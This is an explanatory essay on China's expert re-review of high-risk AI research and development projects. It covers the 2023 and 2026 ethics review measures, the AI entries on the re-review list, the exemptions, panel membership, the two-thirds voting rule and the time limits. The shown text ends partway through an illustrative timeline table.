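# Expert re-review of high-risk AI projects under China's 2023 science and technology ethics rules

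## What is expert re-review, and why did China create it?

Expert re-review (专家复核) is a second ethics review that Chinese rules require for certain high-risk research and development projects. A university, institute, hospital or company first submits the project to an ethics committee, usually its own. If the committee passes it, the organisation applies to a government department, which convenes a panel of at least five outside experts. The panel agrees or disagrees with the committee's opinion, and the committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's answer.

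Only projects on an official list go through this second stage. The 2023 list has seven entries, four on biology and medicine and three on AI. The AI entries are human-machine systems that strongly affect behaviour or emotion, algorithms that can mobilise public opinion, and highly autonomous decision systems for settings with safety risks.

Two sets of rules now apply to AI projects. In 2023, ten bodies led by the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) issued the Measures for Ethical Review of Science and Technology Activities (Trial), or 2023 Measures, which cover every field of research. In March 2026, ten bodies led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) added the Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial), or 2026 AI Measures.

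### The ethics committee and the first review

The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023) make universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies responsible for reviewing their own work. An organisation must have an ethics committee if it works in fields such as life sciences, medicine or AI and its research touches "sensitive" areas of ethics. Other organisations may set one up if they need it. The expert re-review panel mainly judges whether the committee's opinion was lawful and reasonable, so it has little to assess if the first review was weak.

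The 2023 Measures do not define "sensitive". In *企业或需自设伦理委员会*, a client note from the law firm Han Kun, 顾, 尤 and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the word determines which companies must set up an ethics committee, and regretted that regulators had not defined its scope more precisely. A company that does not have to set up a committee is still subject to review. An organisation with no committee, or with one that is not capable of the review, must commission another organisation's committee in writing, as must a researcher who has no employer.

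A committee must have at least seven members, including scientists from the relevant field, specialists in subjects such as ethics and law, and some people from outside the organisation. It must include both men and women. Members serve renewable terms of up to five years. At least five members must attend a review meeting, and a decision needs the votes of two-thirds of those present, so four people can approve a project if only five attend. Outside advisers may speak but not vote.

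The rules cover an AI project if it uses personal data, or if it does not directly involve people or animals but may create ethical risks for health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. The project leader applies to the committee with a research plan, an account of the risks and the measures against them, the funding source and a conflict-of-interest statement. The committee also decides whether the project is on the re-review list. If it reads a list entry narrowly and decides that a project falls outside it, no application for re-review goes to the government.

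Article 15 sets out what the committee examines. Every project must have scientific and social value, risks that are reasonable given its benefits, and workable plans for controlling those risks. For projects with data and algorithms there is a further paragraph:

- **Data.** Collection, storage, processing and use must follow national rules on data security and personal information, and the team needs adequate plans for monitoring security risks and responding to incidents.
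- **Algorithms, models and systems.** Their design, implementation and application must follow the principles of fairness, justice, transparency, reliability and controllability. The ethical risk assessment and the emergency plan must be reasonable, and users' rights must have full and appropriate protection.

These principles give committees no threshold or test for telling a controllable system from an uncontrollable one. Each committee writes its own risk assessment method. *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考* (周, 孙 and 周, 2024), a commentary in a Chinese journal of medical ethics, observed that such methods are scarce and that risk is hard to quantify. The official model it could recommend was guidance on weighing the benefits and risks of new drugs, which is of limited help to a company building a recommendation algorithm.

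The committee can approve a project, approve it with changes, ask for changes and review it again, or reject it. It normally has 30 days to decide. An applicant who disagrees can appeal, but only to the same committee. After approval, the committee generally checks on the project at least every 12 months, and it can suspend or stop the work. If the risk is no greater than that of daily life, two members can review the project without a meeting. For a project on the re-review list, a favourable vote counts only as a preliminary review, and the work cannot start until the expert panel has responded and the committee has decided again.

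### From the 2022 Opinions to the 2023 Measures

Until recently, Chinese rules on ethics review dealt mostly with medicine and the life sciences. The wider system, including expert re-review, goes back to a March 2022 policy document from the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet (full text in 新华社, *中共中央办公厅 国务院办公厅印发《关于加强科技伦理治理的意见》*, 2022). These Opinions on strengthening ethics governance told provinces and ministries to set up expert re-review of committees' findings on high-risk projects. They also called for re-review of high-risk projects with foreign partners, and told the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission, for which MOST acts as secretariat, to draw up the list of high-risk projects.

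MOST published a draft of the Measures in April 2023. An English translation survives as AGORA's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), in a database of AI policy documents. The three AI entries on the list went through consultation without a change of substance. Other parts moved:

- The draft had a list of "high-risk" activities, to appear "in an appropriate form". The final text has a list of activities that need expert re-review, and MOST must publish it openly.
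- The draft's standard for algorithms was one short clause on principles. The final text added the risk assessment, the emergency plan and the protection of users.
- The draft let ministries apply their own special rules if those were "not lower than" the Measures. In the final text such rules need only conform to the "spirit" of the Measures.

Few people outside law firms noticed the last of these changes, but it matters for AI because MIIT later wrote special rules of this kind.

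The final text is dated 7 September 2023. MOST released it on 8 October in its notice *关于印发《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的通知* (2023), and it took effect on 1 December. According to the notice, the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission had agreed to the text.

### The reasons for a second review

Officials mostly explained the Measures as a whole. Xinhua's *China unveils trial guideline on review of sci-tech ethics* (2023) said they were meant to address unclear responsibilities, nonstandard procedures and imperfect mechanisms. The 2022 Opinions had identified similar problems and added that ethics governance had developed unevenly across fields. Zhai Xiaomei, a member of the national ethics commission, told *China Daily* that reviewers had lacked unified criteria and had found it hard to coordinate (Jiang, *Trial guidelines unveiled to tighten management of sci-tech ethics review*, 2023).

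The official case for the second review was brief and rested on the level of risk. Li (2023), in *Setting Ethical Guardrails for R&D*, reported from MOST's newspaper that emerging activities which may pose higher ethical risks go on a list and then through expert review. MOST also published a question-and-answer text on 9 October 2023. The part that 顾 and colleagues relay is about implementation. Ministries and provinces were to write their own detailed rules and build their own re-review mechanisms.

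Higher risk justifies more scrutiny, but it does not by itself explain why that scrutiny should come from outside the organisation. The government could instead have asked committees to meet twice or to vote by a larger majority. 周 and colleagues, writing as scholars and not on the ministry's behalf, offer a better argument. They write that funding deadlines left many committees unable to examine applications in substance, so the committees simply stamped them. They add that most institutes and companies working on AI and similar technologies had no committee, and that some avoided setting one up even though they knew it was needed. 周 and colleagues see re-review as moving the final say from the organisation to experts and the public. This is fair as regards experts, although the committee still signs the final decision. It overstates the public's role, because neither the committee nor the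 panel has to include a lay member.

The researcher He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had created gene-edited babies. A court sentenced him in 2019 to three years in prison for illegal practices that included forging ethics approval documents. A forged approval would be harder to use if the organisation itself had to submit the file to a government department. However, Jiang mentions the case only as the point at which the Chinese public became aware of such risks, so it is more background to the reform than a stated reason for the second review.

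### Which text governs AI projects now

MIIT opened a consultation on AI-specific rules in August 2025. The resulting rules, document No. 75 of 2026, are dated 20 March 2026 and took effect when issued. The ministry announced them on 3 April, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). The full text appears in *清风物语* (2026), a bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

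The 2026 AI Measures leave the 2023 Measures in place. They cite them as a legal basis, use their rules on committees and panels, and defer to them on anything not covered. The 2023 Measures already allow ministries to write rules for their own sectors, and give those rules priority if they are consistent with the spirit of the Measures. The 2026 AI Measures contain a similar clause for ministries with their own special rules, so a health regulator, for example, could keep applying its rules to medical AI.

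For someone following an AI project through the system, the two texts divide roughly like this:

| Matter | Where the rule is |
|---|---|
| Duty to have an ethics committee, its size and its tasks | 2023 Measures, Articles 4–8; the 2026 AI Measures add requirements on expertise |
| Content of the first review | 2026 AI Measures, Article 15 |
| Re-review list for AI | 2026 AI Measures, Article 21 |
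| Where to apply for re-review | 2026 AI Measures, Article 22 |
| Application papers, panel membership, standards and voting | 2023 Measures, Articles 27–30 |
| Exemptions from re-review | 2026 AI Measures, Article 26 |
| Registration and annual reports | 2023 Measures, Articles 43–45 |

The four biological and medical entries on the 2023 list stay under the 2023 Measures.

For AI, the new text changed the first review more than it changed the panel. A committee must now include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. The applicant has to describe how the algorithm works, where the data come from, how the team will test the system and who is likely to use it. The new text replaces the short algorithm paragraph of 2023 with six headings: human well-being, fairness, controllability and trustworthiness, transparency and explainability, traceable responsibility, and privacy.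 Some of the questions under them are fairly concrete, such as whether users can steer and override the system's basic operations, whether it keeps logs that cover data, model and system at every stage, and whether it is robust in extreme conditions. There are still no numerical thresholds.

An organisation without a capable committee can now commission a review from a service centre, a specialised body that a province or ministry may set up for this purpose. The same centre cannot carry out both the first review and the re-review of a project. Article 4 of the 2023 Measures still governs the duty to set up a committee, so that duty still seems to depend on the undefined word "sensitive".

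Neither document is a statute, and neither sets its own fines. Both rely on other legislation for penalties, including, in the 2026 text, the laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress.

MOST coordinates ethics supervision across all fields, while MIIT, together with other departments, is responsible for AI. Ministries supervise reviews in their own sectors, and provinces supervise those in their own territory. Organisations register AI committees and listed AI projects on MOST's national platform, and MOST shares the entries with the other departments. MIIT has launched a pilot programme, which 周 (2026) reported in May in *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务先导计划启动*.

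MOST is still active in this field. On 27 August 2026, its website carried guidance by the medical subcommittee of the national ethics commission on research into AI for medical imaging (刘, 2026, *从原则倡导到精细指导，AI医学影像伦理治理迈出关键一步*). A hospital developing such a system therefore has both MIIT's review rules and the commission's guidance to consider.

Control of the list has shifted toward MIIT. The 2022 Opinions gave it to the national ethics commission, and the 2023 Measures gave it to MOST. Under the 2026 AI Measures, MIIT and MOST draw up the AI list with other departments, and MIIT is named first. The 2026 text has no transitional clause for the three AI entries of 2023. Since the 2023 Measures fill its gaps, the natural reading is that those entries stay in force until a new list replaces them. MOST interprets the 2023 Measures, while MIIT and other departments interpret the 2026 ones. A dispute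 over an AI panel's voting rule could plausibly go to either ministry, because the rule is in the 2023 Measures but applies through the 2026 ones.

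## Which AI projects must go to a panel, and which are exempt?

An AI project must go to a panel if it fits one of the three AI entries on the re-review list in the 2023 Measures and no exemption applies. These entries cover human-machine systems, public opinion and autonomous decision systems. The list's other four entries cover synthesising new species that could greatly affect health, values or the environment; growing animals from embryos or fetuses that contain human stem cells; basic research that alters the genetic material of human germ cells or early embryos; and clinical studies of invasive brain-computer interfaces. For many AI projects, it is unclear whether an entry fits or an exemption applies, because the entries leave their main terms undefined and the exemption depends on how one reads other regulators' rules.

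### What the three AI entries cover

The entry on human-machine systems covers "fusion" systems (人机融合系统) that have a relatively strong influence (较强影响) on people's behaviour, emotions, life and health. "Fusion" suggests equipment coupled to the body, such as a powered exoskeleton or a headset that reads brain signals. It is unclear whether a companion chatbot counts. Chatbots can affect emotions, and Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) mentioned emotional dependence among the risks behind MIIT's pilot programme. But that report does not interpret the list, and a person typing to a chatbot is not fused with it in any ordinary sense.

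The list also doesn't define how strong the influence must be. For new species it requires a "major" impact (重大影响), so the threshold for human-machine systems is presumably lower, but neither threshold is defined. Translations also differ on whether a system must have all the listed effects. The English version of the 2023 Measures from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, joins them with "or". Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, which translates the 2026 text, uses "and". The Chinese list of effects ends with "etc.", which suggests that they are examples and that one is enough.

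The entry on public opinion covers algorithm models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion and guide social consciousness. It sets no minimum number of users and does not distinguish systems built to influence opinion from those that could do so as a side effect.

The entry on decision systems covers a system only if it makes decisions automatically with a high degree of autonomy (高度自主能力) and its developers intend it for settings with risks to safety or personal health. Software that flies a drone over a crowd with no operator seems to meet both conditions. A program that suggests a diagnosis for a doctor to confirm meets the risk condition but may not be highly autonomous. The entry contains no scale of autonomy, such as the levels engineers use for driving automation. It also leaves open whether a system is highly autonomous if a human supervisor can intervene but rarely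 does.

The definitions at the end of the 2023 Measures cover only "ethical risk", "minimal risk" and a few administrative terms, so they do not help with any of this. The law firm Zhong Lun's *Redefining Ethical Boundaries for AI-powered Research?* offers criteria for what belongs on the list: how well people understand and control the technology, how likely and severe the harm is, and whether the activity is necessary. These are sensible, but the Measures do not contain them, and they would help a ministry draft a list more than they would help a committee apply one.

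All three AI entries cover research and development (研发), so the review requirement applies to building a system, and work on a listed project cannot start until the panel has responded. A company that only buys and uses a finished system is not clearly covered, although retraining or adapting the system would probably count as development. The 2026 AI Measures apply to activities carried out within China, so a model that a foreign laboratory develops abroad also seems not to be covered. These are inferences from the wording, and neither text confirms them.

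### The public-opinion entry and the internet regulator's rules

The public-opinion entry resembles a phrase that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, uses to pick out online services for extra checks. It appears in the CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, which Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) translated as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*. Providers of services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" must file their algorithms with the CAC and carry out a security assessment. The two tests differ in several ways:

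| | Re-review list | CAC rules on recommendation algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Can mobilise public opinion *and* guide social consciousness | Has public-opinion properties *or* can mobilise society |
| Object | Models, applications and systems | Services for users in mainland China |
| Timing | Before development starts | Filing within 10 working days of starting the service |

Read literally, the list sets the stricter test of a system's capabilities. A discussion forum may have public-opinion properties because people express opinions there, even if no algorithm guides them. CSET's English version of the list uses "or" here too, which hides the difference. But the list also covers models that never become a service.

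The CAC's algorithm rules do not define their phrase either, but they require regulators to grade services by factors including the type of content, the number of users and the degree of interference in users' activities. An ethics committee could use these factors to interpret the list, but is not required to.

### The 2026 list and who may change it

An annex to the 2026 AI Measures repeats the three AI entries from the 2023 list word for word. Geopolitechs translates the annex, and MIIT's science and technology department gives the Chinese wording in its official explanation, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026). The missing transitional clause makes little practical difference because a separate AI list is already in place and its entries are unchanged.

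MIIT and MOST, together with other departments, may now change the AI list according to "work needs". The 2026 AI Measures set no criteria or timetable for changes and no duty to consult. The 2023 list still contains the AI entries, and MOST can still change that list by itself, so the two lists could come to differ. If MIIT and MOST removed an entry from the AI list but it stayed on the 2023 list, the removal would probably prevail, because special rules for a sector generally take priority over the 2023 Measures, though no article deals with such a conflict directly.

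### The ethics committee classifies its own projects

Article 5 of the 2023 Measures requires the ethics committee to judge whether a proposed project is on the list. Article 10 of the 2026 AI Measures gives AI committees the same duty. If a service centre does the first review instead, it presumably makes this judgement.

A listed project normally waits up to 30 more days for the panel's opinion. The committee must then check on it at least every six months, instead of the usual twelve, and the organisation must enter it on the registration platform. These requirements give a committee inside the company that wants to start work some reason to read the list's entries narrowly.

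Government departments may not notice when a committee considers a project and leaves it off the list, because no article requires the organisation to report it. The Measures also provide no procedure for asking a ministry to classify a doubtful project in advance.

Article 47 of the 2023 Measures provides for penalties after the fact if an organisation or researcher carries out a listed project without the required re-review, and anyone may report a suspected violation. Liability depends on whether the project was on the list, so a committee's mistaken opinion that it was unlisted would probably not protect the organisation. Committee members themselves can face penalties for favouritism or neglect of duty. But the list's terms are so loose that an official would find it hard to prove that a committee had misread an entry rather than interpreted it differently.

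### Vague entries, or flexible ones?

Two honest committees could classify the same project differently, because terms in the list such as "highly autonomous" raise the same problem as the undefined word "sensitive" in the rule on who needs a committee. For example, CSET's introduction to its translation of the 2023 Measures describes the entries as covering AI models that can "manipulate public opinion" and decision systems that "could endanger human life". Both descriptions are narrower than the Chinese text, so a committee that adopted them would send fewer projects to a panel.

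Broad wording is defensible. The 2022 Opinions made "agile governance" a principle of ethics policy, with early warning and continued tracking of risks. A threshold based on model size or user numbers would soon be outdated, and developers could avoid review by staying just below it. A committee reading the project file can also consider the project's purpose and likely users, which a numerical threshold would ignore.

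This case would be stronger if officials had used their power to adjust the list. The AI entries have kept the same content since the April 2023 draft, which China Briefing's *Ethical Review of Science and Technology in China* (2023) summarised. Since then, the CAC and six other bodies have issued rules for generative AI, so committees have had to adapt the entries through interpretation. Published examples of projects that do and do not need re-review would reduce the doubt without fixing a threshold. The 2026 AI Measures let ministries and provinces write detailed rules and let scientific societies write guidelines, any of which could include such examples.

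### When other controls replace the panel

Under Article 34 of the 2023 Measures, a listed project may skip re-review if the state already controls the activity through administrative approval or a similar measure and makes compliance with ethical requirements a condition of approval or part of its supervision. 顾 and colleagues interpreted this exemption as covering clinical trials and work on human genetic resources, though they expected the exact scope to be settled in practice. China Briefing read the draft the same way.

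The exemption makes sense for genetic resources because an expert panel would repeat much of an earlier review. Zhong Lun notes that anyone who collects, stores or uses China's human genetic resources, or provides them abroad, must first pass an ethics review by a qualified committee.

Article 26 of the 2026 AI Measures adapts the exemption to AI. It applies to registration, filing and administrative approval in areas such as recommendation algorithms, generative AI services and deep synthesis (software that generates or alters text, images, sound or video). Article 34 did not name filing, which is a lighter control than approval. The August 2025 draft, in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), already had almost the same wording, so the clause was not a late concession to industry. MIIT describes it as an effective way to lighten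 companies' compliance burden.

A duty to file is not enough by itself, because the regime must also meet Article 26's condition about ethics. The Chinese text puts only a comma between "condition of approval" and "matter of supervision", and CSET's translation joins them with "and". If a regime had to satisfy both, a filing-only regime could hardly ever qualify, and there would be little point in mentioning filing. It is more plausible that either is enough. On that reading, the three regimes compare as follows.

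**Recommendation algorithms.** According to Toner and colleagues' translation, providers must have a system for technology ethics review and may not set up models that violate ethics, for example by leading users into addiction. Authorities can order a provider to correct a breach, and can fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan if it refuses or the case is serious. Ethics is part of this supervision but not a formal condition of filing, since the CAC must accept a filing within 30 working days if the documents are complete.

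The 2022 deep synthesis rules (*互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定*) also require providers to have an ethics review system. The CAC, the telecommunications regulator and the police inspect providers, and they can make a provider suspend services if they find a considerable information security risk. Filing follows the procedure for recommendation algorithms, so the same limit applies.

**Generative AI services.** The link is weaker in *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), where Article 4 contains a general duty to respect social morality and ethics. 解 and 赵 (2023), two lawyers at Han Kun, explain in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that services with public-opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilisation also need a security assessment and an algorithm filing. The rules on recommendation algorithms also cover generative algorithms, so the duty in those rules to have an ethics review system probably applies to most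 public chatbots. If it does not, the exemption would rest on the general duty in Article 4.

In practice, companies may face more ethics requirements when they file than these texts set out. Zhong Lun wrote that a working ethics committee had become a vital criterion for AI companies that want to register an algorithm. Geopolitechs states that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file, but no article of the 2026 AI Measures requires this.

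A guide from the city of Guangzhou, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists four main documents for an algorithm filing: a letter of commitment, a statement on how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm security, a security self-assessment and the information for publication. It does not list a separate ethics approval among them. The statement on responsibility could well describe the company's ethics review system, since that system is part of the responsibility under the CAC's rules.

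Even so, the exemption lets a company show the CAC that it has an ethics committee instead of having outside experts examine what the committee concluded about a particular project. Neither text specifies who decides that the exemption applies. Since the organisation must apply for re-review, it and its committee probably make that decision initially.

### How much of the public-opinion entry is left?

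On the lenient reading, the entry probably doesn't cover much. The CAC's test is broader than the list's, so nearly any system that meets the list's test and reaches the Chinese public as an online service will also need a filing. The filing would exempt the entry's most obvious targets, such as large news feeds, video platforms and public chatbots. The entry would still cover systems that never become a public service in mainland China, including research models, products for foreign markets and perhaps tools built for a single client.

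An exempt project skips only the panel's re-review and still needs its first review. It also seems to stay on the list, so the duties to register it and check on it every six months should continue.

The exemption also creates a timing problem that neither the ethics rules nor the algorithm rules address. Re-review comes before development, while the algorithm rules allow filing up to 10 working days after a service has started. A committee that applies the exemption at the outset therefore has to rely on a filing that may be a year or more away. If the company then cancels the launch, no outside body will have looked at the project.

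### Three invented projects

Suppose a company in Shanghai develops an algorithm that ranks news for each user of its app. The project needs an ethics review because it uses personal data and may affect public order. A committee would have good reason to put it on the list, since ranking news for millions of people can influence what they think about. But the project is probably exempt from re-review, because the company must also file the algorithm and assess its security, and the CAC's rules make ethics a matter of supervision. If the exemption required ethics to be a formal condition of the filing, the project would need to go to a panel. The company also needs a permit to provide online news, but the algorithm rules do not make that permit depend on ethics.

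The generative AI rules do not apply to a university that trains a large language model for linguistics experiments and does not release it, because Article 2 excludes research and use that do not involve a service to the public in China. *平衡与发展* (段, 蔡 and 金, 2023) explains that the drafters added this exclusion after public comments and that it greatly lightens the burden on model development. But because the university has no filing duty, it cannot use the exemption in Article 26. It also cannot rely on a general research exception, because the 2026 AI Measures expressly cover scientific research.

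The need for a panel then depends on whether the model is "capable" of mobilising opinion. Most strong language models are, if the word refers to what a model could do once deployed, because they can write persuasive text in any quantity. If it refers to the model in its actual setting, a laboratory system with a dozen users is not. A committee would probably choose the narrower meaning for a linguistics project, but that would be harder to defend for a project that measures how far a model can shift people's political views. Such a project could need a panel even though a public chatbot with the same abilities would not.

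The third project is software that drives a car through city traffic without a human driver. It makes its own decisions where mistakes can kill people, so it is one of the clearest examples of the entry on decision systems. The entry covers systems intended for risky settings, so early work in a simulator should count too. A driver-assistance system that needs constant human attention is more doubtful, because it may not be "highly autonomous".

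Article 26 does not list vehicles, although its list is open-ended. The developer could also rely on Article 34 of the 2023 Measures, which fill the gaps in the AI text, by pointing to a road-test permit or vehicle approval. That would work only if ethical compliance were a condition of the permit or the regulator supervised it. A purely technical safety test might not be enough, because the committee must also consider matters such as fairness, privacy and traceable responsibility. Unless the vehicle rules cover ethics in one of these ways, the project must go to a panel.

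## Who convenes the panel, who sits on it, and how does it decide?

A provincial department convenes the panel for most applicants, and a central ministry or agency does so for organisations that belong to the central government. Suppose a private company in Guangzhou is developing the driverless-car software described above, no exemption applies, and its ethics committee has passed the project. Articles 26 to 33 of the 2023 Measures set out the next steps, and Articles 21 to 25 of the 2026 AI Measures adapt them for AI.

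### Where the application goes

The company itself must apply, even if a service centre carried out the preliminary review. It applies to the local authority, which is the department that Guangdong's provincial government has put in charge of AI ethics review. The city of Guangzhou cannot convene a panel in its own right, because both sets of Measures define "local" as provincial.

Central enterprises apply to a competent department in Beijing instead, as do universities, research institutes and medical institutions directly under central Party and state bodies. CSET's translation of the August 2025 draft explains that central enterprises are state-owned companies directly under the central government, with leaders appointed by the State Council or central Party bodies. MIIT's official explanation describes the same division.

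This settles a question that the 2023 Measures left open. Under the Measures, organisations apply to the local authority "or" the competent department, with no rule for which organisations apply to which. Chongqing's municipal science bureau kept the same choice in its 2024 guidelines on ethics review, *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引*. The question is still open for the four biological and medical entries on the list.

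It can still be unclear which ministry an organization should apply to. A university run by the Ministry of Education would presumably apply there, but a state-owned carmaker could plausibly apply to the ministry for its industry or to the agency that manages the state's shares. The 2023 Measures refer to the department for the relevant "industry" (行业), but the 2026 text drops that word from its definition, which leaves more room for a parent body to convene the panel.

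If several organisations share a project, the lead organisation applies for all of them. A private company and a central university could therefore affect which government department handles their project by choosing which of them leads it.

The application contains the papers the committee received, the committee's preliminary opinion and anything else the convening department asks for. Because of a small flaw in the cross-references, these papers need not include the newer AI-specific documents, such as the description of how the algorithm works and the testing methods. The 2026 AI Measures refer to the 2023 rule on re-review papers, which in turn refers to the general list of documents from 2023. A careful department would ask for the AI-specific documents anyway, since it is hard to assess the risks of driving software, for example, without knowing how the team tested it.

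### What a service centre may do

The local authority or competent department may run the re-review itself or entrust it to a service centre. The centre must have full-time staff able to do ethics reviews, and a local authority or competent department supervises its work. The 2023 Measures only proposed "exploring" such centres and gave them no part in re-review.

The final text bars a centre from both reviewing and re-reviewing the same project "at the same time" (同时). The August 2025 draft had no such rule, though it already allowed departments to entrust re-reviews to centres, so a centre could have checked its own work. The ban is more sensibly read as covering both stages whenever they take place, because re-review always follows the first review and a literal reading would make the ban pointless.

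The ban applies to each project separately, so a centre could review one of the Guangzhou company's projects for a fee and re-review another a month later. Centres may also sell training and advice, and the ban does not mention advice. A centre might therefore help a company write its risk assessment and then re-review the project, unless its own rules or the supervising department prevented it.

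The 2026 AI Measures also do not specify how much a department can delegate to the centre. The department must set up an expert panel under the 2023 rules, and the centre may handle the "specific implementation" of the re-review. This seems to mean the centre can organise meetings and papers but cannot replace the panel with its own staff. It is less clear whether the centre may choose the experts.

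### Who sits on the panel

Article 28 requires at least five people in all, including peer experts of high academic standing in the project's field and experts in ethics, law and similar subjects. CSET's English translation of the 2023 Measures requires "no fewer than five peer experts" plus experts in areas such as ethics and law, which could mean seven people or more. In the Chinese sentence, the minimum comes after the full list of experts, so it applies to the whole panel.

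A panel for the driverless car could therefore have three engineers, one ethicist and one lawyer. There is no quota for each subject, so a department could appoint more engineers without adding ethicists or lawyers. The Measures require ethics committees, but not panels, to include both men and women.

The convening department chooses the panel's members. 周 and colleagues report that Sichuan's science and technology department prepared for this by building a pool of experts. Research institutions and government departments recommended candidates, and the science and technology department vetted them. Candidates needed a senior professional title or a doctorate, a good record of research integrity, and strong expertise in ethics or a specialist field. The department preferred people with training or experience in ethics review. 周 and colleagues also report that Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong,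 Zhejiang and Jiangsu had begun similar work.

A pool of experts makes it faster to assemble a panel, and vetting them in advance helps keep out unqualified members. But the people who know most about driverless cars usually work for companies that build them, or for universities that work with those companies. The institutions that recommended the experts may later apply for re-review themselves.

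### Conflicts of interest and secrecy

The only absolute bar is that ethics committee members may not re-review a project their own committee has reviewed. Other experts must declare, without being asked, whether they have a direct interest in the matter, and follow the requirements on recusal and secrecy.

The 2023 Measures do not define a "direct interest". Shares in the Guangzhou company would surely count. It is less clear whether a research grant from the company or a job with a competitor would. The Measures also do not expressly exclude an engineer from elsewhere in the company who does not sit on its ethics committee, though a government department would have difficulty defending such an appointment. The applicant has no stated right to see the experts' names in advance or to object to any of them.

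Secrecy matters to a company that has to show its algorithms and test results to people who may work for its rivals. Article 28 tells experts to keep to the secrecy rules but does not require them to sign a secrecy agreement or return documents. 周 and colleagues thought experts' self-discipline was a rather weak safeguard for projects with high risks and high rewards, and they recommended stricter rules on both secrecy and conflicts of interest.

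Chongqing has stricter conflict-of-interest rules for the first review. Under its guidelines, committee members and independent advisers must declare whether they have a conflict, the declaration must be recorded in writing, and a member with a conflict must withdraw from both the discussion and the decision. The city did not extend these rules to re-review panels, although they would have needed little change.

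### What the panel judges

The panel mainly assesses the committee's preliminary opinion, a little as an appeal court assesses a judgment. Article 29 gives it two standards:

- **Compliance (合规性).** The opinion must conform to laws, administrative regulations, other national rules and the requirements of science and technology ethics. This is wider than legality, because an opinion can break an ethical principle without breaking a law.
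- **Reasonableness (合理性).** The opinion must assess the project's potential ethical risks, and the measures against them, fully and appropriately. It must do so in the light of the needs of technological development and the actual state of science and technology in China.

For the driverless car, suppose the committee relied on remote operators who can stop the vehicle. The panel could ask whether the committee considered what happens when the network connection fails. If it didn't, its opinion is probably not a full assessment, even if the car would stop safely.

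The reference to China's development can be read in two ways. It may mean that experts should be realistic and, for example, not demand that engineers explain every output of a neural network when no method can. It could also be used to argue that China should accept more risk because it needs a technology. The wording does not assign any weights. Because the reference appears only under reasonableness, it does not address lowering legal requirements.

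Article 29 also lets the panel examine "other content" that it considers necessary. If a committee has written a thorough opinion about a dangerous project, a panel that reviewed only the opinion might find little wrong, but this clause allows it to examine the project itself. 周 and colleagues write that comparable bodies in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States review ethically high-risk research directly, and that the results help to decide whether it gets funding. In China, direct review by the panel is optional.

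The panel may work in any way it finds "appropriate" and may ask the committee and the researchers for explanations. It does not have to hold a hearing, visit the site or test the system. 周 and colleagues recommended that panels hold full or urgent meetings, visit sites where necessary, and not use a simplified procedure. They also expected panels to apply different standards because there was no mature experience to draw on, so one province might approve a risky project while another stopped a similar one.

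### The two-thirds rule and the split panel

The panel must answer "agree" or "disagree", and either answer needs the support of at least two-thirds of all its members, whereas the ethics committee counts only the members present. An absence or abstention on the panel therefore makes both answers harder to reach.

For a panel of *n* members, the required number of votes is 2*n*/3, rounded up to a whole number. With five members, two-thirds is 3.33, so four votes are necessary. If three experts agree and two disagree, the panel has reached neither answer. The size of the panel affects how easily this happens:

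| Members | Votes needed for either answer | Splits that produce no answer, if everyone votes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 3–2 |
| 6 | 4 | 3–3 |
| 7 | 5 | 4–3 |
| 8 | 6 | 5–3, 4–4 |
| 9 | 6 | 5–4 |

A panel of six is less likely to deadlock than a panel of five, even though it has an even number of members. A 4–2 vote is exactly two-thirds, which is enough under the 2023 Measures.

Neither set of Measures has a rule for a deadlock. The department could presumably ask the experts to discuss the project and vote again, or appoint a new panel. Treating a 3–2 vote in favour as "disagree" would be harder to justify, since that result also needs four votes. But the project cannot go ahead without an "agree", so two opponents on a panel of five can hold it up for as long as the deadlock lasts.

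Chongqing's guidelines repeat the national voting rule and do not cover split votes. Other provinces may have addressed them in 2026. MIIT's pilot programme required provincial authorities to establish their own re-review procedures that year, according to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026), a report from a European standardisation project in China.

Experts also have only two possible answers, so one who would accept the driverless car with a lower speed limit must either agree to the project as it stands or reject the committee's opinion. 周 and colleagues suggested adding agreement with conditions and agreement after necessary changes, but the 2026 AI Measures kept the original two answers.

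### The committee's final decision

The panel's opinion goes back to the applicant, and the ethics committee then makes its decision "according to" (根据) that opinion. If a service centre did the preliminary review, the centre makes the final decision.

A "disagree" probably works as a veto, although the committee signs the decision and this wording might suggest that it could still approve the project. That reading is unlikely because there are penalties for carrying out a listed project that has not passed re-review. An "agree" probably does not oblige the committee to approve, for instance if it has learned of a new risk since the re-review.

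The panel can stop a project, but it can't approve one that the researcher's own committee has rejected. The researcher has no way to ask outside experts for a second opinion.

Neither text provides for an appeal against the panel. Under the 2026 AI Measures, an applicant can object to the committee's decision within three working days, and if the objection is well founded, the committee must decide again within seven working days. That is enough time for a committee to correct its own mistakes, but probably not to obtain a new opinion from a panel. Changing the project and applying again is more practical, and the Measures set no limit on the number of attempts.

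### How long it takes

The committee and the panel each have 30 calendar days. The committee's period starts when it accepts the application, and the panel's when the government department receives the request for re-review. The department must find its experts within those 30 days. If everyone uses the full time, the Guangzhou project might proceed like this:

| Date | Step | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
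| 1 March 2027 | Committee accepts the application | First 30 days begin |
| 31 March | Committee passes the project in its preliminary review | End of the first 30 days |
| 5 April | Local authority receives the request for re-review | Second 30 days begin |
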